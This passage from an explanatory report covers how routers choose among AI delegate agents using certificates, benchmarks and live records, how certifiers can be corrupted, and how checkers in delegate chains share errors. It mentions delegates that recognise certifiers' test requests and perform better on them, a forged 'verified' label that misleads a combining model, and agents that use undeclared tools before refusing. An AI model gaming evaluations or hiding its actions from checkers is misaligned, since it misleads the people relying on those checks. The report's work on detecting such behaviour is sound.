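| Test and sample size | 200 agreements, drawn at random from a private stock and marked by a lawyer | A router can't tell a thorough test from a quick one |
| Result and uncertainty | 0.85, with a 95% range of 0.79 to 0.89 | A router treats 0.85 and 0.83 as different |
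| Date of the test | 3 November 2026 | The certifier renews its signature without testing again |
| Expiry | 3 December 2026 | An old result stays in use |
| Who paid, and earlier attempts | The provider paid; second attempt | A router can't allow for a conflict of interest or a lucky result |
| Revocation | Address of a list that the certifier keeps up to date | A router trusts a certificate that the certifier has withdrawn |

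The expiry date matters because, at the average rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, more than half of model services would change before a one-year certificate expired.

Two other documents can be mistaken for a certificate of ability. A certificate of identity links a key to a name or domain, so it only helps the router identify who published the card. An audit of a provider's procedures might confirm that it tests each new version and keeps customers' documents private, but a provider can do both and still sell poor summaries.

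Evidence from secure hardware or cryptography has a similar limit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such evidence can prove that a stated program produced an output from a stated input. It can also prove that the program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report was right. For a certifier's test, it could prove that the marking program passed 170 summaries, but not that the program judged them correctly.

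### A false "verified" mark

A router also has to confirm that the certifier issued the certificate. In Prakash's 15-task experiment, where a language model combined three delegates' opinions, the average mark was 7.65 with accurate confidence scores and 7.85 with none. It fell to 6.85 when one delegate had a false score of 0.99 and a false "verified" label. Marks also varied most in that condition, with a standard deviation of 2.66.

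Prakash concludes that confidence scores are harmful without verification, and presents the result as a warning about self-reports. But the false record differed from an honest one in both its score of 0.99 and its mark. Either or both may have led the combining model to rely too much on that delegate, so the result fits a warning about forged certificates just as well as one about self-reported scores.

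Separating the two effects would take at least one more condition, with the inflated 0.99 but no mark. It would also take more tasks, because the drop could still be due to chance. With this much variation, an experiment would need about 80 per condition to reliably detect a drop of that size.

A router can avoid the problem by ignoring the mark and checking the signature against its own list of certifiers' keys. The signature must cover the delegate's identity and configuration as well as the score. Otherwise a provider could copy a genuine certificate from a better delegate's card.

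### Certification schemes in 2026

Several projects have designed certificates or outside checks for agents, but none of the five below appears to have shown that its results predict how well a delegate does its work.

Verified AgentFacts is the closest thing to a general format for certificates of ability. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small index, NANDA, that points to a longer signed AgentFacts record for each agent. The record can list the agent's capabilities, its performance on them and the results of outside audits, as signed claims in a standard format. A router can accept claims only from issuers on its own list, require two independent audits, and check whether an issuer has revoked a claim. Some credentials would last less than five minutes, so a withdrawn one would soon stop working. But the format also lets an agent certify itself, so a valid signature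 doesn't always come from a third party. Raskar and colleagues built prototypes of the service that finds an agent's current address, but these don't test whether the audits are any good.

The trust score in Hood's draft for the proposed AGTP protocol also runs from 0 to 1. It can reflect how well the agent has proved its identity, how often it has exceeded its permissions or budget, and how long it has been in service, but it doesn't measure the quality of the agent's work. A delegate that writes poor summaries could get a high score by staying within its limits. Under the draft, new agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60, so a router that ranked delegates by this score would pass over an excellent newcomer.

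Hood lets each issuer use its own scoring formula, as credit bureaus do, and invites bureaus such as Experian to become issuers. The draft's sample agent has an overall score of 0.78, although its four component scores average 0.825. The draft recommends that issuers publish their methods but doesn't require it. It also suggests that routers reject scores more than 24 hours old for simple queries and more than 30 seconds old for purchases. But the timestamp records when the issuer computed the score, so a score computed ten seconds ago may use evidence from months earlier.

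ERC-8004 specifies three blockchain registries, for agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent validation. It has been in public use since January 2026, but without the validation registry, which would hold certificates. A validator could repeat an agent's work with its own money at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof or hardware evidence. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) adds that a validation claim can link to the validator's identity and to its stake or credential, which would let a router check who made the claim and what backs it.

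*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004 on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left out the validation registry because it held too little data. The other two registries were heavily used but unreliable. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and at least one live service. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers behaved like coordinated fake accounts. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

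Software can also test agents against their cards. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source program that reads a card and writes three kinds of request. For a weather agent, the first might be for the weather in Paris, which is within the agent's declared skill, and the second might be to schedule a meeting, which is outside it. The third is a near miss, such as a request for last winter's snowfall in Boston when the card offers only current conditions. A language model then marks each reply for compliance.

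If the tester can see the agent's logs, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used. An agent may refuse a request after already using a tool unrelated to its declared skills, and a single case like this reduces its whole score to zero. A router that reaches the agent through A2A would normally receive only the refusal, so a certifier with access to the logs could detect tool use that the router would miss.

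AgentTrust tests whether an agent keeps to its declared skills, not how good it is at them. A delegate that wrote bad contract summaries and refused all other tasks could pass. Red Hat concedes that the judge may share weaknesses with the agents it grades. The company gives no error rates, and AgentTrust isn't one of its supported products.

### Audits inside secure hardware

With most certificates, a provider can pass the test with one model and serve another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this weakness with a three-step method.

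1. The auditor sends the test program and questions, and the provider sends the model, to a sealed area of a processor. Both send their material encrypted, so neither can read the other's.
2. The sealed area runs the test and signs a record that links the result to digests of the model, the test program and the questions. The record goes into a public log.
3. The provider later serves customers from another sealed area, which compares the model's digest with the log. Each answer comes with evidence that the audited model wrote it.

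They built a prototype for a small Llama model and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The sealed area could not use a GPU, the chip that normally runs such models, so they compared it with an ordinary processor and a GPU.

| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, full precision | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |
| Ordinary processor, quantised model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
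| Sealed area, quantised model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |

According to the prices in the paper's table, the prototype's sealed area cost 48 times as much as the GPU. The introduction's figure of 21.7 times is for the unsealed processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

Even the prototype's prices might be acceptable for an occasional test. Generating 200 contract summaries at 2,500 tokens each would cost $29 and take just over three days, compared with 60 cents and 41 minutes on the GPU.

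Marking is a bigger obstacle. The whole test could run inside the sealed area because software marked all three benchmarks. If a lawyer had to mark the summaries, the hardware could prove which model wrote them but not that the lawyer judged them fairly. A router would also have to rely on the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. And a delegate that used outside tools would depend on programs that the audit didn't cover.

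### Which providers apply for a certificate

Because there is so little experience with certified delegates, the best evidence about certifiers comes from other markets. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied websites that displayed a seal from one of two privacy certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. Edelman judged which sites deserved trust using ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up for sites' mailing lists and installed their downloads to check for junk mail and spyware.

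| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference was still significant after Edelman adjusted for popularity and type of site, and when the comparison included only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

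A certificate should raise a router's trust only if

P(certificate | good) > P(certificate | bad)

which means that good candidates must be more likely than bad ones to have it. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site less on seeing the seal.

Certified delegates can be worse on average than uncertified ones even when the certifier's test favours good candidates. Suppose half of all delegates are good, and a test passes 95% of good delegates and 50% of weak ones. If every provider applies, 66% of certified delegates are good. But good delegates may be less likely to apply because they already have customers who know them, while weak ones have no other evidence to show. If 40% of good delegates and 90% of weak ones apply, only 46% of certified delegates are good, and a router should prefer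 an uncertified one.

The share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members also grew, from none of 61 in July 1998 to 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had to apply later ratings to the earlier membership lists, so these figures assume that sites hadn't changed their behaviour. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that later members benefited from it because users were slow to notice that the membership had changed.

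When an earlier version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. TRUSTe and Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, could both be right because they were measuring different things. TRUSTe mainly checked privacy policies, and its rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or what software it could offer. But users seem to have taken the seal as a sign of general good conduct, and a router could just as easily treat a narrow certificate as a broad one.

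BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local business bureau. Its members did better than average, but only three sites were bad, so this could be chance. It had issued just 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the scheme to new ones. A less strict seal from the same organisation had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy.

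A certifier may be able to test many delegates strictly if software can run and mark the tests. Routers also have an advantage over website visitors, since they can keep records and compare how often certified and uncertified delegates succeed.

### Who pays the certifier

TRUSTe charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year, so it lost revenue whenever it refused or revoked a certificate. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and none led it to require a change from a member.

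Providers can also shop around for a certifier that will pass their delegate. Suppose a weak delegate has a 10% chance of passing any one certifier's test by luck. If its provider tries five certifiers and shows only a pass, the chance of getting at least one certificate is 41%. Requiring certificates from two of the five reduces this to 8% if the tests are independent, but two certifiers that use the same questions are likely to make the same mistake. A certifier could expose shopping by entering each test in a public log before it starts, so that failures are recorded as well as passes.

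The best evidence that better incentives can make certifiers more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories must submit an annual audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed audit system and left the rest in the usual one.

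| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | An independent team repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate |

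In the usual system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. The reform reduced such false readings by 80%. Plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, probably because they expected the regulator to find out how much they emitted.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the reform. The improvement therefore came from the new conditions and not just from hiring more honest firms. The usual system already had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

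Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor. And if plants chose their own auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers.

A marketplace for delegates could copy the design by charging every provider a fee, assigning certifiers at random, repeating a fifth of the tests and paying certifiers more for accurate results. Retesting a delegate is easier than sending a team to a factory. But a marketplace has less power than the regulator in Gujarat, which could cut off a plant's water and electricity if the plant failed to submit an audit. A provider that dislikes its certifier can move to another marketplace. The marketplace may also want lenient results if it earns a commission on every task.

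The 80% reduction may not carry over either. The audits in Gujarat were so unreliable that they had a lot of room to improve. A pollution reading also has a correct value, whereas two honest lawyers may disagree about a summary, so a marketplace would need many repeat tests before it penalised a certifier. Finally, the plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. A delegate that recognises a certifier's requests can likewise perform better on them than on ordinary requests, so repeat tests should come from accounts that the provider doesn't know.

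A price below the cost of the work is a useful warning sign. Auditors charged an average of 24,000 rupees to audit a textile plant, but a full audit cost an estimated 40,000, which suggests that some auditors were skipping measurements. In the contract example, a lawyer on $120 an hour who spent ten minutes marking each of 200 summaries would take about 33 hours and cost $4,000. A certifier that charges $500 for such a test and has no other source of income is probably not doing the marking.

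### Who checks the certifier

Mittal takes up the objection that certificates only move the problem, because the router now has to trust the certifier, and offers several safeguards.

A first safeguard against false certificates is to make the test reproducible. The certifier publishes the benchmark, the random seed and a signed transcript, so anyone can rerun the test. A certifier that made up its results would then risk exposure. But this works only if the questions are public, and providers can train their delegates on public questions. A private test avoids that problem but requires the router to trust the certifier. One compromise is to publish questions once they are no longer in use. Even then, two honest tests of the same delegate on 200 fresh questions each can differ by 7 percentage points through chance, so one repeat wouldn't expose a small exaggeration.

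Public logs are the second safeguard. Mittal models them on Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates behind secure websites so that outsiders can notice improper ones. A log of ability certificates would make it hard for a certifier to change a result later or give different routers different results, but it wouldn't reveal a biased choice of questions. Delegate C in the earlier example succeeded on 95% of short notices and 50% of long agreements. A certifier that tested it on nine short notices for every long agreement would report a quality of about 0.91, while one that used an equal mix would report about 0.73, and every transcript would be accurate in both cases.

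The certifier could also post a bond, which it would forfeit to a harmed client if a repeat test showed inflation. Ignoring any loss of future business, the bond deters a bribe only if

chance of detection × bond > bribe

If a provider offers $10,000 for a false certificate and the chance of detection is 20%, the bond must exceed $50,000. Somebody also has to decide how large a gap between two tests counts as inflation.

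The last safeguard is the router's own results, which Mittal considers decisive because they don't depend on another authority. A router can pool results from all the delegates that a certifier has rated. Suppose a certifier gave ten delegates an average score of 0.85, but their true average is 0.75. Twenty marked tasks from one delegate wouldn't be enough to reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from bad luck. If the router pools 20 tasks from each of the ten, the gap is about four standard errors, which is strong evidence that the certifier's scores are too high. The router can then subtract the usual excess from that certifier's scores, as it would with a delegate's forecasts.

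Pooling results across delegates works less well against a certifier that lies selectively. If it inflates one delegate's score by 0.30 and rates the other nine honestly, the average across all ten is only 0.03 too high, an error too small to detect reliably with 200 tasks. Mittal concedes that colluders benefit until routers have collected enough results to detect the collusion. If nobody can tell whether the finished work was good, the router can't use results to judge the certifier.

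A router can do without certificates because it can test delegates itself. Mittal therefore treats certification as a way to save money rather than the foundation of trust. If a certifier turns out to be corrupt, its clients lose that saving and go back to running their own tests. They also bear the losses from any bad work they accepted before they found out.

### When a few certifiers decide who gets work

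Mittal warns that certification can become centralised. If most routers accept certificates from the same two or three companies, a delegate can lose most of its customers because of one company's mistake. The mistake may also be hard to discover, because a delegate that no router uses has no results to contradict its certificate. Routers can limit the damage by still sending some low-stakes tasks to delegates that are uncertified or poorly rated.

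The cost of testing also favours large providers. Repeating the $4,000 test every 30 days would cost about $48,000 a year. A provider that earns half a cent on each summary would have to sell 9.6 million summaries a year to pay for it. Requiring two independent certificates would double that number. A small provider with an excellent delegate might reasonably decide not to apply, and routers that accept only certified delegates would then never use that delegate.

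A longer expiry period would reduce the cost, but more certificates would describe delegates that have since changed. A certifier could instead run the full test once a year and a smaller one each month. A lawyer can mark 20 summaries in about three hours for $400, and that sample is enough to catch a large drop in quality but not a small one. The full test and eleven monthly checks would cost $8,400 a year. For work that software can mark, such as code that must pass a set of tests, the certifier could repeat the full test every month for little more than the price of the tokens.

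## Setting the routing rule

After a router checks a delegate's identity, ability, cost and certificates, it may have several different figures for the same ability. A routing rule uses those figures to choose a delegate. How much effort to put into the rule depends on how much the router gains from accurate cards.

### What accurate cards buy

In the first LDP experiment, Prakash gave three small models honest cards. Routing by those cards did not significantly improve quality over matching skill names or choosing at random. Quality scores, out of 10, varied so much from task to task that routing by cards could plausibly have been anywhere from 2.4 points worse than matching skill names to 1.2 points better.

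With only three models in the pool, the experiment would probably have missed a real benefit. If the quality scores on the cards were accurate and carried over to the judge's scale, always choosing the best model would beat random choice by about 1.2 points. With 30 tasks per rule and marks this variable, a test can reliably detect only gaps of about 2.5 points or more. The result therefore can't show that accurate cards are useless in a larger pool, but it also gives no evidence that they improve quality.

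Cards saved about 32 seconds on each of the ten easy tasks. But the overall averages imply that the other 20 tasks took about 127 seconds each with cards and 84 with skill names, so cards were slower overall. Card routing also used the most tokens, averaging 1,379 per task against 1,227 for skill names and 826 for random choice.

The card router had also added a description of each model's strengths to the delegates' instructions. Prakash separated the effects of the two changes by running each of the four combinations 30 times.

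| Average mark | Generic instructions | Instructions describing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Routing by skill names | 7.25 | 7.37 |
| Routing by cards | 6.96 | 6.86 |

Neither change had a significant effect on quality. Whichever instructions the model had, easy tasks took 1.7 to 2.9 seconds with card routing and 38.9 to 43.7 seconds with skill names, so the routing produced the time saving. But the skill-name router chose the first delegate with a matching skill. A router that knew only which model was smallest might have saved as much time on easy tasks.

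### Three rules for mixed evidence

Suppose the planning agent has three candidates for its contract summaries. Delegate A declares a quality of 0.95 without evidence. Delegate B scored 0.85 on a benchmark of 200 legal questions. Delegate C has succeeded at 40 of the 50 summaries it has done for the company.

The simplest rule ignores self-declared scores. Prakash argues that delegates cannot fool a router by inflating their scores if it trusts only certified or externally benchmarked ones. Careless certifiers can still mislead the router, and a new delegate with only self-declared scores never gets any work. Applied literally, the rule would also exclude C, because a live record is neither a certificate nor a benchmark.

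A fixed order of sources is almost as simple. The router might use the first available source from a list that starts with a live record, followed by a private test, a certificate, a benchmark and the delegate's own claim. Anyone can see why it made a choice. However, the order ignores the amount of evidence, so three successes in five live tasks would override 170 successes in a benchmark of 200 tasks.

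The third rule counts every claim, but only for as many tasks as the evidence is worth. Each delegate starts with the same estimate, here 0.70 with a weight of 10 tasks, and the router adds each claim to it:

estimate = (10 × 0.70 + sum of weight × score) / (10 + sum of weights)

Suppose the router counts A's unsupported score as 2 tasks and C's 50 live tasks in full. It counts B's 200 benchmark questions as 50 tasks because they only partly resemble contract summaries.

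| Delegate | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | (7 + 2 × 0.95) / 12 | 0.74 |
| B | (7 + 50 × 0.85) / 60 | 0.825 |
| C | (7 + 40) / 60 | 0.78 |

B gets the contract. A can't win by exaggerating further, since even a claim of 1.00 would raise its estimate only to 0.75. If the router counts B's benchmark as 10 tasks instead of 50, B's estimate falls to 0.775 and C wins. B and C tie if the benchmark counts as 12.5 tasks.

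The routing rule then accounts for cost by scoring each delegate as quality − λ × cost. With λ at 0.04, B's lead over C equals the penalty for about one second, so C would score higher if it were two seconds faster.

### Where the weights come from

The weights in this example are assumptions, but each one implies something that the router's owner can check. If a delegate's quality on the benchmark typically differs from its quality on the owner's tasks by s, a reasonable weight is

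weight = q(1 − q) / [q(1 − q) / n + s²]

where q is the benchmark score and n the number of questions. Counting B's benchmark as 50 tasks implies that s is about 0.04, and counting it as 10 implies about 0.11.

Suppose the company has already used 20 delegates with scores on this benchmark, each for 50 contract summaries. The gaps between their benchmark scores and their live success rates have a standard deviation of 0.12. Chance alone would produce about 0.06, which leaves 0.11 for s. The benchmark score then gets a weight of about 11 tasks, and C should get the contract. If the scores are also too high on average, the router should subtract the average excess before applying the weight.

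Few companies have this much data at the start, but live results also correct for a bad weight, one delegate at a time. Suppose B's true success rate on contracts is only 0.70. If the router counted the benchmark as 50 tasks, B's estimate would fall below C's after about 30 live summaries. If it counted all 200 questions, the same drop would take about 150 summaries.

The same evidence should count only once. A provider may list a benchmark score and a certificate that both come from a single test, and adding both would double that test's weight.

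The router in *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) works in much this way. It starts from 8,374 earlier prompts but counts them as only 1,164 for each model. Old results lose half their weight about every 230 requests. A spending control raises the penalty on expensive models whenever the average cost exceeds a set limit.

Taberner-Miller tested it on 1,824 further prompts with three models, the most expensive of which cost about 530 times as much as the cheapest. When one model's quality silently dropped by 18%, the router cut that model's share of the work from 71% to 50% under a medium budget. It kept using the model because the better alternative cost far more. When the most expensive model became almost free, the router sent it more work, and quality rose by up to 0.071. After the old price returned, a version without the spending control went up to 5.5 times over the tightest limit.

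All of this was a replay of stored answers, and a language model's marks were available immediately. A router for contracts might wait days for a lawyer's marks and get them for only some of the summaries. Bao and colleagues' commercial router also starts from earlier results, and its owner can choose whether it keeps learning or stays fixed. A fixed router may be safer when live marks are scarce or unreliable.

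### Changing the rule with the stakes and the setting

An estimate of 0.78 from 60 tasks is safer to rely on than the same estimate from 12. For important work, the router can subtract a margin for uncertainty:

cautious estimate = estimate − 2 × √[estimate × (1 − estimate) / (N + 1)]

Here N is the total weight behind the estimate, including the starting 10 tasks. B's cautious estimate is 0.73, C's is 0.68 and A's is 0.50. If the company requires at least 0.70 for liability clauses, only B qualifies. The margin doesn't allow for mistakes in the weights, so the company should also check whether B still qualifies at a lower weight. At 10 tasks, B's cautious estimate is 0.59, so none of the three qualifies.

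Tomašev and colleagues list criticality and reversibility among the features of a task that should determine how much oversight it gets. A lawyer can correct a bad summary, but a termination notice is hard to take back once a delegate has sent it to the other party. They also propose giving delegates authority in stages, so that one with a short record works under a spending cap and mandatory supervision. They suggest that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks skip the whole procedure, because choosing and checking a delegate could cost more than the task is worth.

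The weights should also depend on who the providers are. These settings would be reasonable starting points for the contract example.

| Setting | Starting estimate | Weight of a self-declared score | Private test before important work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's own delegates | 0.70 | Up to 20 tasks, if the same team's past scores were accurate | After any change to the delegate |
| Known partners | 0.70 | About 5 tasks, more if the partner shares its test results | For each new kind of task |
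| Open market | 0.50 | 2 tasks at most, none for important work | Always |

If A belonged to the company and its 0.95 came from a team with a good record, a weight of 20 would raise its estimate to 0.87, and A would win. In an open market, a starting estimate of 0.50 would lower A to 0.58, B to 0.79 and C to 0.75. The order would stay the same, and B and C, which have substantial evidence, would lose little.

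The starting estimate should reflect how newcomers have performed, including any that turned out to be useless. If it is too high, a provider whose delegate has fallen to 0.55 can return under a new name and start again at 0.70.

### New delegates, old claims and conflicting sources

A new delegate with only a self-declared score would never overtake B, however good it was, so the router has to give it some work regardless of its estimate. Taberner-Miller's router sends each newcomer 20 tasks unconditionally. It adopted a good, cheap newcomer in all 80 trials, within about 142 requests, and rejected a cheap but bad one every time.

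The planning agent could start the newcomer on short notices, or have it summarise a contract that B is also summarising and use only B's version. If the newcomer, like A, has declared 0.95, it would need 18 good summaries out of 20 to overtake B. A delegate with a true quality of 0.70 has about a 4% chance of managing that, but one with a true quality of 0.85 still has only about a 40% chance, so the router should keep sending a few tasks to newcomers that narrowly miss.

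Mittal would have the router discount an expired claim or check it again. One way to discount a claim is to multiply its weight by the chance that the delegate hasn't changed. That chance is about 42% after a year at the average rate of change Chauvin and colleagues observed. B's year-old benchmark would then count as 21 tasks instead of 50, which still leaves B ahead with 0.80. For liability clauses, the router should ignore an expired claim until somebody repeats the test.

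Averaging can also hide a serious conflict between sources. Suppose B then succeeds at only 30 of 50 live summaries. The formula gives 0.72, but the benchmark rate of 0.85 and the live rate of 0.60 are about 3.4 standard errors apart, far too large a gap to be chance. B may have changed since the benchmark, or the benchmark may not resemble contract work. The router should drop the benchmark, which lowers B's estimate to 0.62, and find out which explanation is right before it sends B anything important.

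### When random or fixed assignment is safer

Random assignment is better than routing by score when the router has only self-declared scores from delegates it doesn't know, because following inflated scores can give worse results than chance. It also gives every delegate a comparable mix of tasks, which makes their records easier to compare later. But it suits only low-stakes work, since some tasks will go to bad delegates.

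Once a router has good evidence that one delegate is best overall, sending everything to that delegate is hard to beat. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mixture of general questions. Claude Opus 4.8 alone got 92.3% right, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have got 96.7%. Chen then gave GPT-5-mini a short description of each model's strengths, much like a set of cards, and asked it to choose a model for each question. It chose the best single model every time, so the descriptions did not improve accuracy, and trained routers improved it by almost nothing.

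An owner can calculate the largest possible gain from routing before building anything:

largest gain = share of tasks the best delegate fails − share of tasks every delegate fails

In the private test described earlier, the reasoning model failed on 9 of 60 agreements. If all three candidates failed on five of those, even a perfect router would raise the success rate on these tasks only from 85% to 92%. If the extra testing and checking would cost more than that improvement is worth, the company should use the reasoning model for everything but still test the alternatives from time to time.

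### Chains of delegates

A delegate may pass part of its task to another delegate. Mittal gives the example of a chain of three, each right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent and every step has to be right, the chain succeeds with probability

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

A single delegate with a quality of 0.70 would be a better choice than this chain of apparently stronger ones.

Different models' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the models learn from much of the same material. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs as possible causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors,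 and that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question both got wrong.

In a simple chain, shared errors can help. The chain succeeds 85% of the time if all three delegates fail on the same difficult agreements, but only 55% of the time if no two fail on the same one. The true figure lies between these limits as long as each delegate is still 85% reliable inside the chain.

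That last condition may not hold, because a delegate tested on clean documents may do worse with another delegate's output. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy per step fell over a long task, partly because errors already in the text made further errors more likely. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated work across 52 professional fields and found that even the best models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over long workflows. A router should therefore test the whole chain where it can, instead of multiplying scores from separate tests.

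A check after each step can stop errors from passing down the chain. If it catches a fraction v of the errors and somebody corrects each one, Mittal's formula for the reliability of a step is

reliability with a check = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − v)

where r is the reliability without one. A check that catches half the errors raises each step from 0.85 to 0.925 and the chain from 61% to 79%. If the check only stops the chain, the share of correct results stays at 61%. But the share of wrong results that reach the user falls from 39% to 18%, and the other 21% of tasks end with a warning.

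Shared training does its damage here, because a checker with the same weaknesses as the delegate accepts its mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models are both wrong from their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose the checker is also wrong on 15% of tasks and misses an error whenever it gets the same task wrong. The table applies the formula to each step of the chain. It assumes that the steps are independent and that somebody corrects every error the checker catches.

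| Correlation between delegate and checker | Errors caught | Chain success |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0% | 61% |
| 0 | 85% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 67% |

Choosing a checker from another model family may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the same claims and read their verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The checker's accuracy matters at least as much as its family.

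Adding more checkers brings little benefit for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the relation between pairs of sentences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and the number of independent votes they were worth was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

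Checkers can also make the same mistake because they have the same evidence. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that when several workers rely on one wrong source, a large majority may agree because of a single error. The planning agent should therefore give its checker the original agreement, not just the previous delegate's summary of it.

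Fixed rules don't depend on another model's judgement. For example, a program could check that every clause number in a summary exists in the agreement and that the liability cap is the same in both. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested such rules at the handoffs in six simulated business workflows. In runs that finished or stopped for a good reason, the rules improved the score by 8% to 29% in five workflows and barely changed it in the sixth. But 35 of the 94 stops were false alarms caused by faults in the rules. When Elina counted these as failures, the rules lowered the score in four of the six workflows. The owner should test the rules on past work known to be good before using them to stop work.

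Finally, a warning has to lead to action. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The planning agent's checker should therefore be able to reject a summary, not just comment on it.

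The caller often can't check every step itself. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no contract with C and no access to its work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report along with its own result. B remains responsible for the whole task, so A can record any failure against B and leave B to deal with C.

### Reading the routing log

Owners can often spot routing errors only by looking at many tasks together. For each task, the log should record the estimate behind the choice, the sources and weights that produced that estimate, the configuration, the bill, the result and every delegate that handled the task.

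It should also record the type of failure. Prakash divides errors into seven categories, including failed connections, broken contract limits, lack of ability and poor quality. Only lack of ability and poor quality should lower a delegate's quality estimate. A failed connection is weak evidence of how well a delegate summarises contracts.

The delegate that returns a bad result may not have caused it. Wang and colleagues found that errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run and became visible much later. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human reviewers blamed a different agent in most of those runs. A router that updated its records from such judgements would penalise the wrong delegate.

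| Symptom in the log | Likely faulty source | First check to run |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate takes nearly all the work | An inflated self-declared score or an understated cost, unless the delegate really is best | Recompute the ranking without self-declared entries, then send a random sample of tasks to the others |
| Claimed quality is above observed quality from the first task | The provider's claim, or a benchmark unlike the router's tasks | Compare results separately for each kind of task |
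| Observed quality drops suddenly | An identity or configuration entry that is out of date | Repeat saved prompts and compare the answers with the old ones |
| Cost per task jumps while the listed price stays the same | The token count, or a changed reasoning setting | Rerun a few old tasks and compare the bills in dollars |
| Certified delegates do no better than uncertified ones | The certifier | Pool the results of all the delegates it has certified |
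| Several delegates fail on the same tasks | Identity entries that hide a shared model or supplier | Compare their wrong answers |
| New delegates never get past their trial tasks | The router's starting estimate or weights | Recalculate their estimates with different weights |
| A delegate does well alone but badly in a chain | An earlier delegate, or the handoff | Give the delegate a clean copy of the same input |
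| Failures come in bursts across unrelated delegates | The router's own software or a network fault | Sort the failures by error type and time |
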